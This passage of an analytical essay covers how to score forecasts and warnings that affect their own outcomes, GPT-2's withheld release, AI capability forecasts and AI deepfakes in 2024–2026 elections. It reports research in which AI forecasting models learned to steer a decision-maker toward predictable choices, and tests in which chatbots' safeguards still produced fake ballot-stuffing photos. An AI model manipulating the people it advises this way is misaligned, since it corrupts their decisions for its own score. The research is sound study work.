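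This removes the forecaster's reason to lie about plan A but doesn't add a reason to be honest about it. In the table, both forecasters have a penalty of zero because the liar's 25% for plan B was accurate and no hospital tried plan A. To reward honesty about both plans, someone has to try both.

#### Making forecasters compete

Hudson scores each forecaster by subtracting the average of the other forecasters' scores from that forecaster's own. Steering the minister towards a predictable plan then gives no forecaster an advantage, because it makes the outcome easier for all of them to predict.

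Suppose two forecasters both understate plan A's chance of success as 20%, and the minister goes by the more optimistic forecast for each plan. If either switched to the honest 50%, the minister would pick A, and the honest forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.25 against the rival's 0.34, so lying together is unstable. Hudson also proves that only zero-sum scoring can achieve this, if the scoring rule has to treat actions, outcomes and forecasters alike.

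Hudson tested the idea by training small AI models to forecast eight outcomes for each of eight actions in a simulated world. Without competition, the models learned to steer the decision-maker's choice. Their accuracy across all the actions fell sharply after an early gain, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy and results both kept improving. This training also removed manipulation that models had already learned.

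The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. This seriously limits how well they apply to public warnings, where forecasters usually disagree because they have different evidence or read it differently. In one version of the experiment, Hudson made the forecasts differ by randomly switching off parts of the model. The method still worked, but the disagreement was much milder than that between people who expect a catastrophe and people who think the idea absurd. Zero-sum scoring may also discourage forecasters from sharing evidence, since helping a rival lowers their own score.

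### Scoring a single warning of catastrophe

A government can't randomly ignore a warning of catastrophe to keep its forecasters honest, and nobody can repeat the catastrophe to estimate its probability. These limits rule out inverse weights, scores based on repeated trials, and Perdomo's coin tosses.

Forecasters can still compete, because the organisers can compare them on whichever branch occurs, but they may disagree mainly about the other branch. Suppose a warner puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% without a response and 1% with one, while a sceptic says 0.1% either way. If the government responds and nothing happens, their Brier penalties are 0.0001 and 0.000001. The sceptic wins by a trivial amount, and their main disagreement, over the risk without a response, is never scored. Payment by result also works for a single decision in principle, but the absence of a catastrophe in one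 case may be due more to luck than to the advice.

The organisers can do better by scoring something the response can't change. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes how to score a recommendation, whether or not the decision-maker follows it, against an outside outcome. During Storm Charles, for example, the organisers could have judged advice to close schools by the wind speeds the weather service later measured. They would have had to agree beforehand how much a closure is worth at each wind speed.

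Man-made dangers rarely have an indicator as independent of the forecast as the wind, but forecasters can be scored on an intermediate indicator if somebody measures it before anyone responds. A person who warns about AI-enabled hacking could forecast whether a particular model will break into a test network next month. The ordinary Brier score works for that question as long as the forecast doesn't change the model or the test. Forecasters can also predict only a short time ahead. Boeken and colleagues cite a COVID-19 project in Germany and Poland that did this so that new public health measures would have little time to affect the numbers.

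These methods score parts of a warning, but not the step from a successful test attack to a catastrophe. Chan's simpler proposal for that step is to pay experts a fixed salary whatever they forecast and penalise them if an audit finds that they misreported. The organisers don't have to wait for the event, and the expert gains nothing by making it more predictable. Chan suggests that auditors could demand an expert's documents, but the method assumes that larger misreports are more likely to be caught. As Chan acknowledges, a false forecast may look just as plausible as a true one. At best, an audit of private notes and models could show that a warner believed the 30%, though that belief could still be wrong.

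## How should a warner's track record be judged?

Scoring rules and audits work best when someone sets them up in advance. Usually nobody has, so people deciding whether to heed a new warning can only look at the warner's past warnings, many of which were followed by little harm. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years on a similar problem for his book *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked experts to give probabilities for political and economic events, such as whether a government would lose ground at the next election, and then waited to see what happened. On average, their forecasts were barely more accurate than giving every outcome the same chance.

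### Three excuses, and a claim that resembles them

Tetlock also recorded how the experts explained their misses. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, describes three common defences.

The first explanation was that the event had almost happened. This is sometimes true, but hardly any of the experts made the same allowance for rivals whose predictions had failed. A fair judge can ask whether a warner who claims a near miss would accept the same claim from a sceptic.

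Others said the event had not happened yet. They saw irreversible trends and thought the questions had covered too short a period. Collins replies that these experts held such different ideologies that only a few of them could be right about the long run either.

A version of "not yet" can still be reasonable. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* describes a doctor who warns a patient that nobody knows whether 100 mg of an experimental drug is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning about 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient ignores it each time, until a 1,000 mg dose kills the patient. The earlier warnings weren't failed predictions, because the doctor said only that the dose might be dangerous, and the danger rose with each dose.

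How quickly we should lose confidence in a warner depends on the probability they gave. Suppose a warner puts the risk at 2% a year, a sceptic puts it at zero, and we think each is equally likely to be right. Three years without the predicted event should lower our confidence in the warner only from 50% to 48.5%. If the warner had said 90% a year, our confidence should fall to 0.1%.

The third defence was "I made the right mistake", meaning that erring on the side of caution was better. This can justify a decision, but it doesn't make a forecast more accurate. Someone who thinks an attack has a 3% chance can say so and still recommend calling up the reserves. When Tetlock adjusted his scores to allow for such errors, the experts he called hedgehogs, who relied on one big idea, still did worse than those who drew on many. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) want intelligence agencies to use accuracy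 measures that separate probabilities from value judgments, partly because the agencies get blamed for both false alarms and missed attacks.

"Our warning prevented it" can also be an excuse. A true claim of prevention refers to a response whose date, size and mechanism other people can check. The claim is most convincing when the warner said beforehand what response would be enough and how much risk would remain after it. A warner who first mentions the response after the deadline deserves much less trust.

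### Judging decisions by how they turned out

People who judge warnings also make mistakes. A passage from Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting*, quoted in Bet On It's *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch*, describes how they replace the hard question of whether a judgment was reasonable with the easy question of whether it was correct.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five experiments on whether outcomes affect how people judge decisions. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose to go ahead with a bypass for a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05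 when he died, although they knew the odds were the same. Over all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. Of eight students asked whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but all seven had shown the bias.

Twenty students is a small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues found the effect again when they repeated this experiment online with 692 people, this time comparing separate groups (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

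Another of the 1988 experiments comes closer to choosing whom to trust. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine another student drawing cards for both of them, with each of them winning $20 for a red card. In one version, the other student drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of colours, then from an ordinary deck.

| Result of both draws | More willing to let the student choose again | Less willing | No change |
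|---|---|---|---|
| Won | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Lost | 3 | 12 | 14 |

The loser had made the better decisions. A black card from the mystery deck is a reason to switch decks, and a red one is a reason to stay, but both students switched.

In a third experiment, students rated a man's choice to take $200 for certain over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated it 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. So the cautious choice got more credit when people could see the loss it had avoided, which they can't do when a warning works.

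Outcomes are still useful evidence in some cases. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can reveal something about what the decision-maker knew, especially if that person has a motive to mislead the people judging the decision. Outcomes can also improve probability estimates for a series of similar decisions. Neither reason applied when the students rated the bypass decision, because they had all the relevant information.

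### A procedure for past warnings

A judge who wants to avoid both the warner's excuses and outcome bias can work through five steps.

1. **Recover the exact claim.** Find the event, the probability, the deadline and any conditions in documents from the time. Memory won't do, since many of Tetlock's experts recalled giving higher probabilities to what happened than they really had.
2. **Examine the response.** Check that the warning caused one, and that it was large enough and early enough to matter. If not, the warner can't claim prevention.
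3. **Check the intermediate indicators.** Look for a successful test attack, for example.
4. **Find out what the sceptics predicted.** Compare the two sides on the same points, using what each wrote beforehand. A warner can be wrong by a wide margin and still be closer than everyone else.
5. **Score what can be scored, and leave the rest undecided.** A forecast whose condition never held goes in the undecided pile, and it earns the warner no credit for prevention.

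The fourth step is often the hardest, because sceptics tend not to write down numbers. Tetlock and Mellers recommend adversarial collaborations, in which opponents work together on a test that both accept. The Forecasting Research Institute's study of disagreement about AI risk was one such collaboration.

### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue any text in fairly convincing prose. The company published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and held back the full version, with 1.5 billion. *Pretrained AI Models* (2019) reproduces the company's list of possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing.

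The list described what people could do with such a model. It gave no probability, scale or date, so it cannot be graded with a Brier score. It did imply that the model's text would fool readers and that somebody would soon want to use it that way, and these two claims can be checked separately.

The response is unusually easy to trace, because the company that gave the warning also acted on it. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Following its example, the developer Hugging Face declined to release the large GPT-2 model, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of their own model, Grover.

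It is less clear that the response was large enough. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One student said he had reproduced it with computing power from Google but kept his version private for similar reasons. Later that month, two recent Brown University graduates published a full-size replica. The restraint therefore kept a model of this size from the general public for about six months, and it could not have stopped a government or a well-funded group.

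The intermediate indicators support the first claim. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the full model scored 6.91, compared with 6.72 and 6.07 for the next two sizes down. In an earlier test, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for New York Times articles, though a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 that wrote propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

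The second claim did much worse. When OpenAI released the full model, it wrote that it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The company accepted in its longer report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), that the threat from people with little skill was less immediate than it had thought.

Sceptics offered little to compare this with. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His was the better judgment of the near-term danger, but no one can score it as a forecast. His own institute had also held back a model.

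GPT-2 is a rare case because the response to the warning ended. After November 2019 anyone could download the full model, so people could see what happened when it was no longer withheld. If withholding it had been preventing a surge of fake news and spam, the surge should have come then, but no wave of abuse is known to have followed.

The comparison is imperfect because machine-written text is hard to spot, so smaller campaigns may have gone unnoticed. The company itself said it could not be aware of every threat. People also had nine months to prepare, which they would not have had if the full model had come out in February. But the preparations were modest. The company's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. It's hard to believe that such preparations were all that prevented widespread misuse.

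The warning about GPT-2 was right about what the model could write but overstated how soon people would abuse it, and withholding the model probably averted little harm. The broader claim that language models would help people deceive others at scale had no deadline, and GPT-2's history can't settle it. The misuse of later models may support that claim, but it doesn't show that withholding GPT-2 prevented anything.

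OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, offered a different defence in 2019. He said that AI researchers would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and would have to create them if none existed. This is a respectable form of the "right mistake" defence, because it concerns the decision and doesn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. The defence had some success. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the staged release caused debate but that some people still recommended the tactic. It also describes how Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but somebody leaked the model 12 days after the first hosted release.

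### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of harm

Many AI warnings combine a forecast of what AI will be able to do with a forecast of the harm that will follow. A warner's record on one may be a poor guide to their accuracy on the other. GPT-2, for example, could do what its makers feared, but few people seem to have used it that way.

Capability forecasts are much easier to score because they are rarely self-defeating. Nobody responds to a prediction of high maths scores by making AI worse at maths. However, a forecast could still prove self-defeating if it led to a law that slowed AI development, and optimistic forecasts may attract investment that helps them come true. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from several groups, including his own, with 18 months of progress.

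| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
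| AI solves a famous open maths problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most about both tests. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that experts underestimated it less, and that AI company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Some of the people who worry most about AI have also overestimated how fast it would progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI reaching superintelligence during 2027. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. At that rate, something they expected to take a year takes 16 months. This error is much smaller than the 28-year error on the maths problem.

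The table's five rows aren't independent tests. Todd blames many of his misses on one uncertainty, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and anyone who wrongly expected it to slow would have forecast too low on several measures at once.

These results greatly weaken one reason some people had for dismissing warnings of harm, which was that AI would not be capable enough for decades. Warnings that apply only once AI reaches a certain level of capability may also be tested sooner than people expected.

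They don't show that the harm will follow. For that, someone has to misuse a capable system, or the system has to go wrong by itself, and in either case the safeguards have to fail. Todd's own review shows that capability can be a poor guide to effects. Most forecasters, including him, badly underestimated what AI could do but correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters allowed it to compare people's accuracy on short-term questions with their views on long-term risk. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that level by then. But across the 38 questions with known answers, people's accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes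 were by 2100. This isn't a clean test of skill at forecasting AI, because many of the questions were about other subjects, such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. Still, it gives no support for treating a forecaster's good record on benchmarks as proof of good judgment about extinction, whether or not that forecaster is worried.

### Does the procedure favour alarmists?

A sceptic could object that the fifth step is too lenient on alarmists. It leaves any warning that provokes a large response undecided, so someone could raise repeated alarms, cause expensive precautions each time and never be marked wrong when nothing happened. Their incentives would resemble those of managers before Y2K, who risked more blame for doing too little than for doing too much.

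When people respond to a warning and nothing bad happens, it is hard to tell whether the threat was real, but a long series of warnings is easier to judge than a single one. Suppose someone issues ten warnings, people respond to all of them, and nothing bad happens. If all ten threats were real and each response had an 80% chance of stopping its threat, we would expect two threats to get through, and the chance of ten quiet outcomes would be only about 11%. Someone who began by giving equal odds to "all real" and "all imaginary" should then give "all real" about 10%. Because responses seldom work every time, a perfect record is a reason to suspect that the threats were not real. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the responses work. If they worked 99% of the time, the same record would lower the probability of "all real" only from 50% to about 47%.

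Judges can also look at how much of a warner's record is undecided. Warners who never give a number or a deadline, or never forecast an intermediate step, have chosen to avoid every test. They may be right, but they have no track record to cite.

The opposite objection is that the procedure penalizes forecasters whose warnings are heeded. A forecaster whom everyone ignores gets a clear result, and becomes famous if the disaster comes. But one who persuades a government to act in time may never be able to prove that the action was needed. If judges require that proof before they trust the forecaster again, they will give the most credit to forecasters whose good warnings were ignored.

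People should have to prove that a warning prevented harm only if they want credit for the prevention. A lack of proof doesn't make the warning wrong, and judges can still ask whether it was reasonable given what people knew at the time. Baron and Hershey suggest re-examining decisions that turned out badly in the same way. This remains partly unfair to warners who were heeded, because they will have fewer scored forecasts than those who were ignored, and less chance to show that they were right about what mattered most. Forecasts of intermediate steps can make up some of the difference.

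## Did preparation stop election deepfakes in 2024, or was the threat overestimated?

OpenAI held back GPT-2 because it feared that people would use AI to deceive others on a large scale. Many people had the same fear before 2024, when much of the world was due to vote. By then almost anyone could use AI to make a deepfake (a realistic fake image, recording or video), and many expected deepfakes to disrupt the elections. But researchers afterwards found little sign that they had.

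### The warnings and the incidents behind them

In October 2023 Nancy Gibbs, the director of Harvard's Shorenstein Center, said that history would remember 2024 as "the first AI election", according to Harvard Magazine's *AI and Democracy* (2023). In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and said that AI was amplifying them. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* quotes Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, who compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb". *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a prediction of a "tech-enabled Armageddon".

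None of these statements came with a probability or a size of effect, so nobody can score them. In Farid and McIsaac's *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (2024), a written debate, the computer scientist Hany Farid said that AI misinformation would "definitely impact" the election but that nobody knew by how much. His claim would be true if AI misled even one voter. The advocacy group Protect Democracy made a more careful forecast in *How generative AI could make existing election threats even worse*. It expected AI to worsen existing threats but thought AI unlikely to create new kinds.

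A fake recording in Slovakia made the danger look real. It spread online two days before the election of 30 September 2023, and in it the leader of the Progressive Slovakia party seemed to discuss buying votes. It appeared during a legal quiet period, when the media could say little about the campaign. The party lost to Robert Fico's Smer by about five percentage points, and some commentators called it the first election swung by a deepfake. The recording would have changed which party came first only if it made about one voter in 40 switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, and nobody has shown that it did.

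In the second incident, in January 2024, up to 20,000 people in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. The political consultant who hired him said he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. Biden won the primary by more than 50,000 votes.

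### What governments and companies did

| Date | Response | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Arizona officials rehearsed AI attacks on election offices | One state, for two days |
| 8 February 2024 | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that its robocall rules cover AI voices | Automated calls in the United States made without consent |
| 16 February 2024 | Twenty technology companies signed an accord in Munich on deceptive election deepfakes | Worldwide, but voluntary |
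| From May 2024 | Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, widened its labelling of AI content | Content that users disclosed or Meta could detect |
| By November 2024 | About 20 US states had laws on election deepfakes | Mostly labelling rules, or bans close to an election |
| The month before the US election | OpenAI refused over 250,000 requests for images of candidates and Biden, and Meta refused 590,000 | Each company's own image generator |

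The warnings prompted some of this. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that helped run the Arizona exercise, describes it as preparation for AI attacks in 2024. One scenario used a fake recording of a state official ordering offices to keep polling places open because of a court order that didn't exist. But the FCC was reacting to the Biden call rather than to a forecast, according to Nisos' *AI-Enabled Digital Messaging*.

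Several of the responses were weaker than they look. Rules against deceptive robocalls had existed for years. Midjourney, which ran a popular image generator, did not sign the Munich accord. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a new California law after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, sued.

The largest numbers are counts of refused requests, from OpenAI's own report and Silicon Republic's *Meta claims AI content made up less than 1pc of election misinformation*. But 590,000 refused requests don't amount to 590,000 prevented deepfakes, because many people probably wanted a joke and one person could ask dozens of times. Anyone with worse intentions could also use another tool. From August 2024, for example, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, could make images of Harris and Donald Trump with few restrictions.

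### Counting the fakes

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. For each case, they judged whether the maker meant to deceive and, if so, what the same deception would have cost without AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their results as *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*.

Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases they examined. In one, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a copy of his own voice to talk to voters. Four of the other 39 were financial scams, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception worldwide. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a voice actor or a Photoshop expert could have produced each deceptive item for a few hundred dollars at most.

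The database contains only fakes that journalists noticed, and a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, which began earlier, has 133 entries. The cost comparison is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a few hundred dollars is hundreds of times more than the $1 that the Biden audio cost. That difference would matter to anyone who wanted to make thousands of fakes, though few people seem to have wanted to so far.

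Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, followed several elections as they happened. They confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election of July 2024, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). An earlier count, reported in King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* (2024), found AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023. That count is probably too low, because it was published in May 2024, before some of the 112 elections had taken place.

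The institute found more AI disinformation in the US presidential election, though still only a moderate amount. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* describes how the researchers tracked the spread of three well-known deepfakes. The ten most influential accounts that shared one of them, the Harris parody, all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans, and none showed signs of being a bot. Its spread peaked after Elon Musk, who had publicly backed Trump, reposted it. Another deepfake showed a Secret Service agent smirking as a gunman tried to kill Trump. Of the ten accounts that did most to spread it, three were news organisations, which made clear that the video was fake, and a fourth was a fact-checker.

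The researchers concluded that such fakes mostly strengthened what people already believed. But 48% of Americans in one survey said that political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. People are poor judges of what changed their minds, so this is weak evidence of real effects, but tracking who shared a video can't measure those effects either. Stockwell's *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* claims only that there is "no conclusive evidence" that AI disinformation meaningfully affected any result in 2024. If half a percent of voters switch from one of two candidates to the other, the margin moves by one percentage point, which can decide a close race. None of these studies could have detected a change that small.

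Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the main elections of 2024. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said its existing policies had "proved sufficient", according to PetaPixel's *Meta Claims AI Content Was Less than 1% of Election Misinformation* (2024). The figure is a share of ratings and doesn't measure how many people saw each item. Fact-checkers also choose what to check and can miss a convincing fake. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that Meta's policies kept it low, and Meta had an obvious interest in saying they did.

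### Why more fakes may not change more votes

Simon and Altay think the warnings rested on a mistaken idea of how persuasion works. Extra misinformation can affect an election only if people see it and it changes what they do. AI makes fakes cheaper to produce, but voters have no more time to look at them, so each new fake competes with everything else on their screens. They also argue that demand matters more than supply. People who distrust vaccines, for example, look for websites that agree with them, and those websites already offer more than they can read.

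Campaigns find it hard to change votes even when they spend heavily and make true claims. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments on American general elections, in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. In a larger experiment, a campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months and barely changed turnout.

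Those experiments tested ordinary campaigning, so they are weaker evidence about a fake recording of a crime that appears two days before the vote, when the victim has no time to reply. Conversation with a chatbot may also persuade better than an ad. Simon and Altay accept that chatbots have changed people's minds in experiments, on subjects from conspiracy theories to vaccination, but researchers paid the participants to talk to the chatbots. Outside the laboratory, a campaign has to find people willing to talk to one.

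Their argument deserves extra weight because they made it before the elections. Simon and Altay had published their doubts in 2023. Kapoor and Narayanan had also predicted that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation, because the hard part was distributing misinformation. Neither pair quantified their prediction, but both gave a reason that later evidence could have contradicted. However, Kapoor and Narayanan later decided which deepfakes counted as deceptive, so they were assessing their own forecast.

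### Did the precautions make the difference?

If precautions kept the harm low, places with fewer precautions should have suffered more harm, but there is little sign that they did. According to *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024), elections in Pakistan, Indonesia and India involved more AI than most, but much of it came from the candidates themselves. In Indonesia, Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, won after using AI cartoons to look friendlier. In India, people used deepfakes more for trolling than for spreading false information.

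Bangladesh voted in January 2024, before the Munich accord. By then, someone had used a tool that cost as little as $24 a month to make a fake news broadcast accusing American diplomats of interfering in the election, as Ingram recounts in *AI-generated deepfakes are not the problem*. It is unclear whether the broadcast affected anybody's vote, and the result could hardly have shown an effect because the main opposition party boycotted the election. None of these countries was a clean comparison, since Meta's policies applied there too, and fewer fact-checkers may mean that more fakes went unrecorded.

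Simple editing often served the same purpose as AI. In India someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict victory for his opponent. In Britain a video of the MP Rachael Maskell looked like a deepfake but was real footage from 2015 that people passed off as new, according to Verdict. Researchers call these cheap fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a count in which cheap fakes were seven times as common as AI fakes in the US election, and in Bangladesh they were over 20 times as common.

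Cheap fakes may have been common partly because safeguards had made deepfakes harder to produce. If so, the safeguards changed the method of deception without reducing the amount. Two of the biggest falsehoods of the American campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, did not depend on AI.

Nobody stopped the best-known deepfakes from reaching their audience, either. The Biden call went to thousands of phones, and the Harris parody went viral. Covert propaganda networks on Facebook and Instagram mostly failed to attract an audience, according to Interaksyon's *Meta says gen AI had muted impact on global elections this year* (2024). Meta also said that it had quickly labelled or removed AI misinformation, so its account is consistent with both successful preparation and an overestimated threat. In Taiwan, fact-checkers exposed deepfakes about the outgoing president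 soon after they appeared, which may have limited the damage.

There is better evidence for deterrence. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) looked at how influencers, political consultants and others were using AI. Many of them made its use obvious, or used it to promote a candidate instead of smearing one, to reduce the risk to their reputations and the risk of legal trouble. The study contrasts this with explanations that rely on cost, quality and distribution, including Kapoor and Narayanan's. The Biden call fits too. The FCC fined the consultant $6 million, prosecutors charged him with felonies, and PolitiFact notes that nobody repeated the stunt during the campaign. (A jury acquitted him in 2025, which may weaken the lesson for the next person.)

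But consultants feared lawsuits and embarrassment long before deepfakes existed, so deterrence alone doesn't show that the warnings worked. The warnings can be credited only with any fear they added by making voters and reporters quicker to look for fakes and prosecutors more eager to make an example of someone. They probably did add some, but nobody has measured how much.

### What a list of known fakes leaves out

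Researchers can't see most of what people send on encrypted services such as WhatsApp, which many voters rely on for news. They can instead compare election results with polls, since a hidden fake that moved many votes should make the two differ. The Turing Institute found limited evidence that AI made any expected winner lose. But polls are often wrong by several points, so this comparison would detect only a large effect. The researcher Zeve Sanderson, in *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections*, describes people who study the question as "still working in the dark", which is fair given the data.

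Deepfakes can also do harm without changing a vote. In August 2024, Trump claimed that Harris had used AI to fake a picture of a large crowd. The crowd was real, and thousands of people had seen it (Atlantic Council, 2024). Others claimed that Biden's televised address on leaving the race was fake. This is the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain when they can dismiss real evidence as AI-generated.

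The warnings may have made this problem worse. During the British campaign, people decided that a Reform UK candidate did not exist because his profile picture looked AI-edited. He was real, and received online abuse. Stockwell blames persistent exaggeration of the AI threat for creating conditions in which such theories thrive. Warnings about fakes can also make voters more suspicious of genuine pictures, and any estimate of the harm the warnings averted should account for this harm.

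Stockwell reports that people made deepfake pornography of female British politicians, many of whom said it had distressed them. The precautions did not prevent this harm, which does not depend on whether deepfakes sway voters. If it discourages women from standing for office, it will also change elections in a way that studies of persuasion would not detect.

### The elections of 2025 and the American midterms

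The fakes became more convincing in 2025. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes scams, attempts to keep people from voting, and disinformation that was harder to debunk than before, and says that some political parties made the problem worse. According to AI CERTs, a training company, a fake news broadcast in October claimed that Ireland's presidential election had been cancelled and appeared to show the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. She won with 63% of the vote. *Countdown to the Midterms* (Linzer and Harper, 2025) agrees that AI caused no catastrophe in 2024 but warns against mistaking that success for stability.

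They were right that it would not last, at least in the quantity of AI content. American campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads. One ad showed a Democratic Senate candidate laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11" (Xinhua, 2026, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?*).

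The restraints were weak. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that there was still no federal law on AI in elections and that more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose their use of AI. When Brennan Center researchers tested popular chatbots between February and October, the chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, sometimes including their own (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) reports that, in tests of the companies' safeguards, several chatbots produced realistic photographs of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox. Companies were still trying to prevent harm from deepfakes around election day, as Newton (2026) describes in *The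 frontier labs launch election war rooms*.

The midterms are therefore a partial test of what happens when political AI content becomes common, much as the full release of GPT-2 tested the decision to withhold it. The ads did not sway voters, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). James Talarico, a Democrat who was among the candidates opponents deepfaked most, won his Senate race in Texas.

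Talarico's victory doesn't show that the attack ads failed, because Republicans lost heavily across the country and he may have won despite ads that lost him votes. Opponents also have most reason to attack a candidate who is doing well, which can make attack ads look useless even when they work. And most of the $187 million bought openly political advertising. Viewers know to distrust a rival's ad, but not an anonymous recording that seems to have leaked. The midterms are good evidence that a huge increase in AI content need not overturn elections, but much weaker evidence about covert fakes.

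Worry has meanwhile shifted from voters believing fakes to voters doubting what is real. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026), experts say voters might stop believing real things. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that election officials share that fear. It also cites a survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had asked a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Chatbot persuasion has therefore hardly been tested at the scale of an election, and low use in 2026 does not guarantee low use in 2028.

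### How much each explanation carries

The warning that deepfakes would swing national elections was mostly an overestimate. The difficulty of persuading people explains more of their limited effect than the precautions do, because people were hard to persuade even in countries with few rules, when nobody blocked the fakes, and in 2026, when AI ads were widespread. The availability of simpler fakes made without AI explains much of the rest, since people could have used them to deceive voters even if the precautions had stopped every deepfake.

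Preparation probably explains more of one narrower result, the small number of secret fakes that professionals made of their opponents, though old laws and ordinary fear of exposure also contributed. The FCC's quick action after the fake Biden robocall may well have prevented imitations, but even the original call, which reached its targets, did not come close to changing the election result.

Local elections remain the weakest point in the sceptics' case. Stockwell notes that in small contests voters may be more open-minded about candidates and fewer fact-checkers are watching. A fake that swayed a few hundred voters on the last day could decide such a race. Its effect would probably not show up in the studies of 2024 or the national results of 2026.

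## Do safeguards explain the absence of mass-casualty attacks using AI?

Security researchers and AI companies have warned for years that a chatbot could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and some companies have built safeguards to prevent it. By early December 2026, nobody had publicly linked a mass-casualty biological or chemical attack to help from an AI model. Researchers therefore have no known cases to count, unlike those who study election deepfakes.

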